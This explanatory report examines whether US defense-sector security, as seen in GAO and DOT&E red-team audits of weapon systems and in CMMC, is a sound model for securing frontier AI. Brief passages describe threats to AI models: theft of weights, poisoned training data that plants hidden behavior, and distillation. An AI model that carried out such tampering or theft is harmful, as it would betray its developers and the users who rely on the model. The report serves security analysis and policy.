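# Is Defense-Sector Security a Reliable Model for Securing High-Stakes AI?

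## What is defense-sector security, and why is it proposed for AI?

Defense-sector security is the set of rules, technology and institutions that armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors use to protect their systems and secrets. Since 2024, some researchers and policy writers have proposed it as the model for protecting the most advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that a few private companies now hold AI systems that foreign states would spend heavily to steal, and that only the defense sector has long experience defending against such states. Most public evidence on how well defense-sector security works comes from the United States, because it publishes the most audits.

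### Weapons, secrets and suppliers

The phrase "military-grade security" runs together three activities that have different owners, different rules and different records.

Defense-sector security includes the engineering of weapon systems. A modern aircraft or missile is full of computers, and its designers have to keep an enemy from jamming them, feeding them false information or taking them over. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, buys these systems from private manufacturers. One of its offices, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing, and the Government Accountability Office audits the programs for Congress.

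Protecting classified networks and secrets is a separate field. Intelligence agencies and security officers do this work to keep information from people who should not have it, and most of what AI proposals borrow from the defense sector comes from this field.

The rules for private contractors are looser and reach much further. Suppliers keep drawings, specifications and other sensitive but unclassified material on ordinary company networks, and DoD set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check how they guard it. *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*, by Feder, Grilli and colleagues, reports that the program covers an estimated 338,000 entities, 230,000 of them small businesses. In July 2026 DoD suspended the program's second phase, which was due to start that November. Industry executives had warned that the program was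 pushing small suppliers out of military work, as Stone reported in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). The government's own research suggested the same, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

During the pause, contractors assess themselves against a federal list of controls called NIST SP 800-171, and the government leads some evaluations against the same list, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. DoD is therefore still rewriting the branch of defense security that looks most like an AI company's situation, in which commercial firms hold things that a foreign state wants.

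### The basic tools

Protecting secrets starts with classification, which means marking information by the harm its release would do. Executive Order 13526 sets three levels for the US government: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Top Secret covers information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after investigating things such as their criminal record, debts and foreign ties. They must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular document. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarine propulsion has no right to read classified material about spy satellites. Agencies divide the most sensitive information further into compartments, which only named people can access. These restrictions limit how much any one traitor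 or careless employee can give away.

Highly classified intelligence stays in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), a room or building that the government has accredited for the purpose. The construction rules cover walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing. They also address the faint radio and electrical signals that electronic equipment gives off, because an eavesdropper with good instruments can sometimes use them to reconstruct what a machine is processing. Protection against this kind of eavesdropping, known by the code name TEMPEST, includes metal shielding and power-supply filters that reduce the signals.

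A system protected by an air gap has no connection to outside networks, so data enters and leaves only when somebody carries it on a drive or disk. When two secure sites must exchange data over a line, they encrypt it with devices that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, has approved for classified traffic.

Before any of these systems goes into service, a designated official reviews the evidence on its controls and known weaknesses and signs an authorization to operate. The official accepts the remaining risk by signing, but the signature doesn't show that testers tried to break in and failed.

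### What an AI developer has to protect

The most obvious asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring, and for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words.

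Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind the models, are harder to protect than weights. Weights take up terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing when they are being transferred. An engineer can memorize a model's design, and many more employees need to know the design than need access to the weights. Partly for that reason, RAND, a US research organization, limited its study to the theft of weights.

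AI developers need to protect the integrity of their models as well as their secrecy. Without stealing anything, an intruder can alter the weights or add poisoned examples to the training data, planting hidden behavior in a model that the owner then ships to customers. The running model also needs protection. Someone with stolen credentials can use it for forbidden work without copying it, and a rival can collect its answers in bulk and train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists models, research, inputs and outputs among the things to defend.

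### RAND's five security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level (SL) is defined by the class of attacker it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

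| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight control over who can touch the weights, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
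| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that shield data while in use, integrity tests of employees, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

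Thiergart and colleagues describe the top class of attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes much the same point about the upper end of SL4.

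The scale also takes requirements from defense practice. SL3 calls for the NIST SP 800-171 controls and, in future, the highest tier of CMMC. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented intelligence. RAND did not test whether that protection stops the attackers SL5 is meant to withstand. In the same study, RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

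### The case for the defense model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*, which includes a chapter on lab security titled *Lock Down the Labs*. He expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board, within a few years, and expected the systems that followed to decide military competition between the United States and China. If so, he argued, AI would become the top target of every intelligence service in the world, and private companies could not protect it on their own. He noted that Microsoft regularly loses data to state hackers. He also cited an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably steal a model's weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something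 close to a government project would reduce the chance to below 10 percent.

Aschenbrenner argues that companies lack the government's authority to vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison, as well as the NSA's knowledge of how state attackers work. He therefore asks for air-gapped data centers, guarded like military bases, for training and running models. All researchers would work in SCIFs with security clearances and strict compartmentalization, and the NSA or a similar body would continually attack the defenses to test them.

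The chapter's comparisons show how easily the different parts of defense security can be confused. The chapter argues that AI secrets deserve the same treatment as B-21 bomber blueprints, that the networks should meet the rules for compartmented intelligence, and that present lab security is "probably worse than a random defense contractor making bolts". The bolt maker follows the contractor rules, which are far less strict than the standard for protecting the bomber.

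Aschenbrenner concedes, in half a sentence, that the government's own security record is imperfect. Yet his chapter's list of state hackers' achievements includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. As a private-sector counterexample, he cites quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets rather well even though employees could reveal the most valuable ones in an hour's conversation. He takes this as proof that labs could do much better against ordinary espionage, though not against a state's full effort.

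Sella Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND study, puts more weight on economics in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, arguing that companies will underinvest in security because they bear only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign power plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that do not. Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national program to create "optionality," meaning that the government would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether anyone must use them. The program would cover hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. It would start with small pilot facilities and move on to government-owned data centers costing tens of billions of dollars, run through public-private partnerships like those of the Department of Energy's national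 laboratories. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception of staff.

This plan goes well beyond transferring existing practice. Nevo says no facility today can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and that presumably includes military facilities. Defense agencies would serve as funders, builders and mock attackers, and much of the technology would be new to them too.

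*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) focuses mainly on physical infrastructure. The two brothers, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured data centers with former special forces operators. They argue that security "can't be bolted on later" because Chinese factories make many key components and secure sites take years to build. Perrigo's TIME article on the report, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, highlights an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could idle a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The brothers take no position on whether the US should start a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but they argue that one begun with today's data centers could fail from the start.

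Outsiders cannot check much of this. The public version blacks out the details of the $20,000 attack, and many of the sources are anonymous. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Harris and Harris also write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US labs, and that insiders had told them states regularly stole weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so the claim of regular theft rests on testimony. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence against it, since national security experts told RAND that the great majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public.

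Advocates now make a more modest case. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, argues that AI companies face threats from states that no company can meet alone. It therefore wants the government to share classified intelligence with them and pay for protections that make no commercial sense. It also calls for personnel vetting "adapted" to AI, which is well short of requiring every researcher to work in a SCIF. The circle of advocates is small, however. Nevo is a senior author here too, and three co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the paper's recommendations.

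### The skeptical reply

RAND's interviewees agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. At the extremes, some experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The pessimists probably reason that a model, unlike a secret locked in a vault, has to run to be useful. Its weights have to sit in working memory on thousands of chips, which need software updates, spare parts and technicians, and customers must be able to send it questions and receive answers. An attacker could get in through any of these routes, so closing most of them is not enough. RAND's own SL5 benchmark keeps the weights on an isolated network "except for production use", which is the hard part to secure. Measures strict enough to work might also slow a company so badly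 that it would adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent.

I find no good answer to this in the advocates' writings if the goal is certainty.

The advocates mostly aim lower than that. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* grants that AI companies are far from secure against states and that becoming so would slow research a lot, but holds that the level of security matters even below the top. Under RAND's classification of attackers, leading states can run standard operations more than a hundred times a year but top-priority ones only a handful of times. This suggests that a system that stops the standard operations removes most of the danger from states, though perhaps not the worst of it.

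### Three claims to test

The proposal to model AI security on defense-sector security depends on three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

1. Defense institutions secure their own systems well. Audits of weapon systems and the history of thefts and leaks from classified networks bear on this directly, as do the cases where protection has held.
2. Their methods fit AI. Even a perfect record in guarding bomber blueprints would not settle this, because blueprints do not have to answer questions from the public, and nobody can corrupt a blueprint by tampering with what it learns from.
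3. Involving defense institutions would deliver those methods. An AI company that brought in the government might get the NSA's best attackers, or it might get forms, delays and a certification program like CMMC, which DoD has had to suspend in part because its own suppliers struggled to bear it.

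## What did testers find when they attacked US weapon systems?

Before a major US weapon enters full service, the military tests it in conditions meant to resemble combat, and these tests now include attempts to hack it. Authorized testers who attack a system as an enemy would are called a red team. Their reports are the most direct evidence of how well defense institutions secure their own systems, but most of the detail is secret. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) read a selection of these reports and published what it could. The testers found weaknesses in nearly every system they attacked that could have made its mission fail.

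### The 2018 audit

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported mission-critical cyber weaknesses in nearly all the major weapon programs that went through operational testing from 2012 to 2017. Test teams quickly took full or partial control of systems with fairly simple tools. GAO reviewed test reports from those years on selected weapon systems and interviewed the military's test organizations, the NSA and nine program offices, which manage the purchase of particular weapons. At the time, DoD planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its weapons portfolio.

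In one case, two testers gained initial access to a weapon system within an hour and full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens live and manipulate the system. A third made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams were able to copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

Testers often got in through passwords. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems ran commercial or open-source software with its default password still in place, which testers found on the internet. Another system used a standard control that limited each user to the functions their job required, but its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. Some systems were so fragile that a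 simple scan, the first step in most attacks, shut parts of them down. Testers had to stop one test for safety reasons after a scan.

One of the better systems kept out remote attackers but failed against people who could get physically close to it. DoD divides such people into insiders, who have authorized access, and "near-siders," who don't but can still reach the equipment, such as a visitor touring a Navy ship. Protection against only remote attackers would be of limited use to an AI company, because technicians have to enter the buildings where the model weights are stored.

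Program offices already knew about some of the vulnerabilities. In one system, they had fixed only 1 of the 20 from an earlier assessment, and the new test team used the same flaws to take control. Officials told GAO that they had found a solution, and they blamed contractor error for the failure to implement it. A team testing another system exploited 10 flaws from earlier assessments.

Operators also did poorly at detecting attacks. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another deliberately made its activity easy to notice, and the operators still missed it. In one test the intrusion alarm correctly flagged the attack, but its indicator was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack that knocks it offline, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Several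 systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that nobody read.

Operators who knew about an attack often could not stop it. In one test, they spotted the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to get their system working again.

Few of these failures required a highly skilled attacker. The controls often existed, but somebody had set them up badly or stopped paying attention to them. Yet many program officials told GAO their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber test. Officials at one DoD agency could offer only a list of installed controls as evidence. An authorization to operate can rest on the same kind of evidence, so an AI company that copied the paperwork could have the same false confidence.

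### Why the known flaws were only a fraction

GAO concluded that DoD did not know how many weaknesses its weapons had, because the tests were too short, too gentle and too narrow to find them all. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours with the system because outside circumstances cut its test short. A determined enemy could spend months or years on it. Testers in a hurry look for the easiest way in, so their reports leave out any routes they had no time to try.

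The test teams also imitated fairly weak attackers. DoD sorts attackers into four tiers (nascent, limited, moderate and advanced), and the teams mostly stayed at or below moderate. Advanced attackers combine several sources of intelligence and study a target in detail over a long period. They look most like the state operations that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, though RAND's security levels don't match DoD's tiers exactly. Most of the systems in the audit failed against much weaker attackers.

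Testers could not attack large parts of some systems. One weapon depended on its manufacturer's corporate network, which the testers had no permission to attack. Another team could not use classified networks to reach its target, and some teams had to simulate a weapon's links to outside systems. The tests generally skipped industrial control systems and devices without an internet connection, and none of the tests in the audit covered counterfeit parts. Some weapons had never had a cyber test, because they were too early in development, they had entered service before DoD began such tests, or officials feared that testing would disrupt operations.

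Secrecy made the flaws harder to fix. DoD typically classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher, which hides them from colleagues as well as enemies. Officials in the Secretary of Defense's office who were assessing weapons' weaknesses could not tell other programs what they had learned. Some operators and defenders lacked the clearance to read about threats to their own systems. Experts told GAO that designers could repeat a flawed design in new weapons because they did not know it had caused trouble elsewhere. AI companies that compartmentalized their research would risk the same problem.

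### How far the audit can be trusted

The audit has limits. GAO picked its nine program offices on purpose, to cover each military service and several kinds of weapon, so their answers do not represent all programs. It also withheld the names of the systems and warned that each example applied only to the system it came from. The broad finding has firmer support than the examples because DoD's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), had reached much the same conclusion in a 2017 report.

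The weapons were also still in development, so their makers had a chance to fix the flaws before troops received them, and may have fixed some. The tests mostly reflected older practice. DoD had cybersecurity policies for decades but began applying them to weapons only a few years before the audit.

Some program officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received design information and access that an enemy would lack. Test organizations and the NSA rejected this, answering that real attackers have more money and no deadline, and that the extra information substitutes for the months a capable enemy would spend gathering it. I think that answer is mostly right, since looking up a default password doesn't require design documents. But the complaint weakens the most famous number, because an hour's work by testers with that information and access is weak evidence of how long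 an outsider would take.

One DoD test official argued that the time a break-in takes is a poor measure of a system's security, because an attacker with months to spare does not care whether a password takes hours or days to crack. GAO agreed and kept the nine-second password example only to illustrate how easily the team got in.

I think the audit's biggest limitation for the AI question is its lack of a comparison group. The same teams did not attack AI companies, banks or hospitals, which might have done just as badly. The audit shows that weapon programs fell short of what their own missions required, but it cannot show that a typical AI company protects its systems better.

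The GAO report also covers weapons engineering, while the AI proposals borrow mostly from the agencies that guard secrets. The NSA and Cyber Command were not responsible for checking most weapon designs, though NSA officials told GAO that they would advise a program if it asked. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how good the NSA is at security, but they do show that a department can employ some of the world's best attackers and still buy weapons with default passwords.

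### What changed between 2013 and 2023

DOT&E's annual report covers two kinds of cyber testing. One examines the weapons that DoD is buying. The other, the Cyber Assessment Program, examines the armed services and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The program began in fiscal 2003 on orders from Congress. It covers working military networks, including some classified ones, so what it tests is closer to the protection that AI companies would be copying.

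The weapon tests had been finding vulnerabilities for years before the audit. In fiscal 2013 the office identified 400 vulnerabilities in 33 systems and judged that earlier testing could have caught about 90 percent of them, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Cybersecurity Still Needs Much Work* reported that the next year's tests covered more than 40 systems and found weak passwords, outdated software and unnecessary network services. Nearly every program tested that year had significant vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Nearly every U.S. arms program found vulnerable to cyber attacks* (Shalal, 2015). Michael Gilmore, the director at the time, said that program managers had worked on the problems from previous years and that security was improving, but the new tests had uncovered new flaws.

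The outer defenses of the commands' networks did improve. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, DOT&E noted in an annual report from around the time of the GAO audit that red teams sometimes had more difficulty breaking in. The office did not think the gains were outpacing the growing abilities of foreign adversaries. By fiscal 2023, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, perimeter defenses were effective at most of the commands and services assessed, and defenders more often stopped a red team before it reached its objectives.

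Testers who got past the perimeter usually succeeded. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* drew on nearly 40 assessments of commands and services and more than 60 tests of systems that DoD was buying. The office very rarely saw defenders detect a break-in quickly and respond effectively. Red teams used stolen credentials to move between networks, gain more privileges and take critical information at will. Four years later, DOT&E again found that red teams generally succeeded once they were inside. It also warned that a persistent enemy would very probably get through any perimeter, given enough time.

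DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, which summarizes a review of exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2020, reports that defenders had particular trouble detecting intruders who were moving through a network in search of a target. An intruder with a stolen password can look much like the employee it belongs to. The usual remedy is Zero Trust, a design that assumes intruders are already inside and keeps checking every user and device. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E wrote that even a partial version could help if experienced defenders ran it, but a year later it had still not seen a complete one in use. Detecting intruders at this stage matters to AI companies because a thief who wants model weights has to find them inside the network and copy them out without attracting attention.

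Attackers can also switch to a different route. In fiscal 2023, according to DOT&E, relatively simple attacks that sent harmful code or commands by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. Other attacks directly target the internal data links and control systems of an aircraft, ship or vehicle. Jeff Jurgensen, a Pentagon spokesperson, told DefenseScoop that such attacks become more attractive to an enemy as ground networks improve, though they are harder to carry out. Meanwhile, DoD was moving classified data into commercial clouds whose underlying infrastructure its red teams could not test independently.

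### Red teams are weaker than state attackers

All these results depend on the attackers' skill. The red teams belong to the armed services, and the NSA certifies them. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E described a widening gap between the teams' abilities and those of hostile states. Several teams imitated enemy malware and methods well, but most worked at the moderate level or below, and none could routinely operate like an advanced state. Skills at several certified teams had declined so far that DOT&E could no longer use those teams effectively.

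Two years later DOT&E compared the teams with what US intelligence knew about advanced attackers. It found that the teams had too little time on the networks, limited tools and weaknesses in technique. It also found that exercise rules were unrealistic and that nobody planned a complete campaign. By 2023 the teams had lost many of their experienced operators, and the office expected rebuilding to take many years. Private companies pay better. GAO cited a 2014 estimate that top security specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above DoD's pay scale.

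Secrecy also limits these tests. In 2023 DOT&E reported that its assessment teams could not fully imitate the most advanced adversaries because the intelligence on them was so highly classified.

Commanders also seldom let the teams do serious damage during exercises, because a crippled network would spoil the rest of the training. DOT&E warned in fiscal 2021 that this gave troops and leaders a false sense of confidence, since they rarely got to practice recovering from a major attack. The restriction matters less for the theft of AI models. DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity* describes exercises that mostly limited attackers to gaining access and copying information out, so they did test the two steps that worry an AI company trying to protect its weights.

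DOT&E has tried to narrow the gap by giving red teams more time. Exercises usually last a week or two, but in what the office calls persistent cyber operations a team stays on a network much longer and can look for less obvious weaknesses. DOT&E reported that by fiscal 2019 these operations had found critical vulnerabilities that earlier work had missed. It admitted that a shortage of planners and operators in fiscal 2021 made the operations "more 'part-time' than persistent." One operation in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months and used three red teams.

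If a moderately skilled red team breaks into a system, a better attacker probably could too, but if it fails, that is only weak evidence that China's best hackers would also fail. Nevo's plan for the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter could face the same shortage of skilled testers. Those agencies have their own operators, who may be much better than the services' red teams. But frequent attacks on AI companies would need many skilled people, and DoD has struggled to find enough for its own tests.

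### The results for fiscal 2025

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, rated 6 of 12 systems survivable, meaning roughly that they could withstand the attacks they would face in combat. It rated four not survivable and two partially survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. This appears to be an improvement over the previous nine years, when 40 of 132 systems, or 30 percent, were rated survivable.

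I would not read much into the jump. Even if the underlying rate had stayed at 30 percent, a batch of only 12 systems would contain six or more survivable ones about one time in eight. The rating also covers more than hacking, since a system may have to withstand missiles, jamming or chemical weapons. And the 12 systems were not a random sample. DOT&E issued 28 system evaluations that year, but in many of them it lacked the data for a full assessment or had not planned to make one.

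The testing itself had familiar problems. DOT&E reviewed 26 test efforts and judged 16 adequate, 6 partially adequate and 4 inadequate, much as in earlier years. The limitations it listed included networks or subsystems that cyber testers could not touch, which GAO had also reported in 2018. The testers still needed more people with expertise in cloud systems, radio links and AI. A year earlier, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) had described a similar lack of facilities, tools and expertise.

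The Cyber Assessment Program carried out more than 70 assessments in fiscal 2025, including six persistent operations. DOT&E reported that red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access. Better defenses probably explain at least part of this. The teams' loss of experienced attackers could also be a factor, and the public figures do not separate the two. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, which DOT&E took as a good sign because it meant that crews were noticing the attacks and reporting them.

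Physical access remained a problem. Specialist teams tested the security of DoD buildings in nine missions and found weaknesses at multiple sites that would let an intruder go on to enter the computer networks. The program also finished a multiyear study of how well one Air Force complex protected its research and development in peacetime. It found vulnerabilities that exposed data and worked with the Air Force to fix them. This assessment may be the closest in the report to an AI lab's situation, because the target was research that an enemy would want to steal without being noticed. DOT&E gave no public details about what was exposed or for how long.

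The public assessments have become less clear. In 2019 DOT&E stated that critical missions remained "at high risk of disruption" from enemy cyber operations. In 2023 it expected that an advanced enemy would probably degrade critical missions in a conflict until DoD developed effective defenses and practiced using them. The fiscal 2025 chapter on the same program contains no overall judgment and no count of vulnerabilities. It mostly describes activities, and network owners received the detailed results in classified form.

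Some tests take place without DOT&E oversight. In July 2025 DOT&E stopped overseeing operational tests of the Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, an anti-ship missile system for Navy vessels, so it will not assess the system's resistance to cyberattack, although the Navy does not expect to finish testing until fiscal 2027. DoD's effort to modernize its office software and login systems had only one operationally realistic test during the year, a cyber assessment, and DOT&E did not have enough staff to observe it.

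GAO did not name the systems whose passwords and alarms had failed, so nobody outside the government can check whether DoD fixed these problems before putting the systems into service.

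## Why do defense programs field systems with known weaknesses?

Many of the flaws that testers found in US weapons, such as default passwords and logs that nobody read, would have cost little to fix. They persisted largely because of how DoD buys weapons. Program managers are responsible for cost, schedule and meeting performance requirements, and contractors are responsible for fulfilling the contract. For decades, neither the requirements nor the contracts included much about security, so the people who could have fixed a weakness seldom had a reason to delay a weapon over it.

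### Requirements that left security out

Before DoD develops a weapon, it sets a few key performance parameters, which are capabilities the system must have. Engineers design around them, and senior officials measure the program against them at each major decision. According to GAO's 2018 audit, DoD's main requirements policy did not tell programs to make surviving a cyberattack one of these parameters until 2015. Officials on the Joint Staff, which reviews requirements, said that the early studies comparing possible designs had not considered security either, so DoD could choose the more hackable of two proposals without knowing it.

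DOT&E and the services' test agencies told GAO that before about 2014, program offices tried to avoid cyber assessments on the grounds that they had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. Without such requirements, managers had little reason to agree to an assessment, because a bad result would bring delay and expense, while a good one would not help the program reach any goal on which superiors would judge it. Test officials added that many people in DoD did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons.

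Defense programs had plenty of warning. GAO reported in 1996 that attackers had seized control of entire defense systems, some of which supported weapons. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises DoD, warned that any device with software or a processor was a potential point of attack. DoD spent much of that period protecting its networks and office systems rather than its weapons.

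GAO concluded that DoD probably has "an entire generation of systems" whose designers gave too little thought to security. Adding protection to a finished weapon costs more than designing it in, and a well-protected new system takes on some of the risk of any older system it connects to. The 2015 change applied mainly to new programs, so GAO expected that weapons built under it would not reach operational testing for many years.

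### What the contract asks for

Private companies design and build most weapons, and they owe DoD only what the contract specifies. GAO quotes DoD's own guidance: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it."

In 2021 GAO published an audit of how five programs had written security into their contracts. The programs were buying a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three of the contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when DoD awarded them. GAO could not fully assess the other two, because one contract's requirements were in a classified document and the other contract covered only an initial design.

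DoD later added cybersecurity requirements to three contracts, but only one contract's were detailed. The other two contracts received general statements that the system should follow DoD cybersecurity policy. Contractors told GAO that they often see phrases such as "be cyber resilient" in requests for bids and cannot tell from them what to design. DoD could be exact about other requirements. One contract specified how much vibration the system had to withstand in transit by land, sea and air, with separate requirements for jet and propeller aircraft, and also covered dust, sand and fungus.

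Vague wording also makes it hard for DoD to reject a poor product. If a contract requires a vehicle to reach 60 miles an hour and it reaches only 55, the contractor has clearly failed. But none of the five contracts GAO reviewed explained, when it was awarded, how officials would verify any cybersecurity requirements. Under such terms, a contractor could deliver a badly protected weapon and still meet the contract, leaving DoD to pay for the repairs.

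Five programs are a small sample, and GAO did not pick them at random. DoD also awarded their contracts in 2015 and 2016, before the services told programs how to apply its new security policy, so later contracts may be better. But some services have been slow to issue guidance on writing security into contracts. The Air Force already had such guidance, and GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps produce their own. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 the Navy told GAO that it expected to finish the guidance for itself and the Marines by the end of fiscal 2028, seven and a half years after the recommendation.

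The Navy command that buys aircraft had already drafted workable standard contract language, under which the government's and the contractor's security teams meet soon after the award and agree who will implement each protection. At the time of the audit, nobody was promoting this language to the rest of the Navy.

### How checklists took the place of tests

In 2014 DoD adopted the Risk Management Framework, a six-step process for securing its systems. A program first rates the harm a breach would do. The rating determines a starting list of roughly 300 to 500 protective measures, called controls, which the program tailors to its weapon. The program then puts the controls in place and has assessors check them. An official authorizes the system to operate, and the program monitors it from then on.

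A list of required controls suits both parties to a contract because the contractor can price each control and the government can check it on delivery. A promise to keep intruders out is much harder to price and even harder to keep. Officials at one program in the 2021 audit tried to specify results instead of controls but could not agree on terms with the contractor. In the only contract with detailed security requirements, most of the requirements named controls that the system had to have.

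The testers had repeatedly found controls that were present but useless. DoD's guidebook for program managers states that the framework alone does not make a system resilient and that only testing can verify resilience. The framework's steps can also become a formality. Officials at one program chose all their controls before they rated the risk that was meant to guide the choice.

Testing became more common. All five programs in the audit had carried out or planned cyber assessments, and one had changed its design because of the results. But when GAO reviewed 42 major programs in 2020, it found that 14 had not completed any cyber assessments.

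In September 2025 DoD announced a successor to the framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, and criticized the old process for relying on static checklists and manual work. The new one covers a system's design, building, testing, connection to the network and operation. It calls for automated, continuous monitoring and for tests based on real threats. This answers much of GAO's criticism of checklists, but officials are still under pressure to field weapons, and they can accept the risks that monitoring reveals as easily as they accepted risks under the old process.

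### Slow patches, scarce specialists and secrecy

Even a manager who wants to fix a flaw may have to wait. Officials at one program told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. A weapon's subsystems depend on one another, so a change to one can disrupt others, and a patch that breaks an aircraft's software could kill the crew. Leaving a known hole open for months can therefore be safer than installing an untested patch. Some deployed weapons also have to return to particular locations before anyone can update them.

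To make such trade-offs well, people must understand computer security, the particular weapon and DoD's purchasing rules. Program officials said that general IT certifications do not teach this combination. People who learn it on the job often leave for better-paid private work. Programs seem to lack skills more than staff, since all five in the 2021 audit had filled their cybersecurity posts. Senior officials still doubted that the right experts were involved early enough in the design.

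Secrecy makes these decisions harder. Officials running one heavily connected weapon told GAO that it was only as secure as the weakest system it connected to, but classification kept them from learning about those systems' weaknesses. If an enemy hacked a weapon, intelligence agencies would not give its program office details of the attack. Managers who can't learn about a threat will struggle to justify a delay or a bigger budget to counter it. GAO accepted that DoD had a good reason for the restrictions, because foreign spies collect this kind of information.

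### Checking the contractors' own networks

Before DoD set up CMMC, its certification program for contractors, it required suppliers that handled sensitive information to follow NIST SP 800-171 but mostly took their word that they did. CMMC was supposed to replace some of that trust with inspections.

| Level | Companies covered | Requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those holding only basic contract information | 15 | Yearly self-assessment |
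| 2 | Those holding controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | Self-assessment for some, outside assessors for others, every three years |
| 3 | Those working on the most sensitive unclassified programs | The same 110 and 24 more | DoD's own assessors, every three years |

The first phase of CMMC began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. According to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the second would have required outside assessments of contractors handling controlled unclassified information from November 10, 2026. Two later phases would have added Level 3 and then extended the rules to all relevant contracts by late 2028. The suspension in July 2026 left contractors mostly assessing themselves. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told clients to expect DoD to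 remove outside certification and Level 3 from contracts that already required them.

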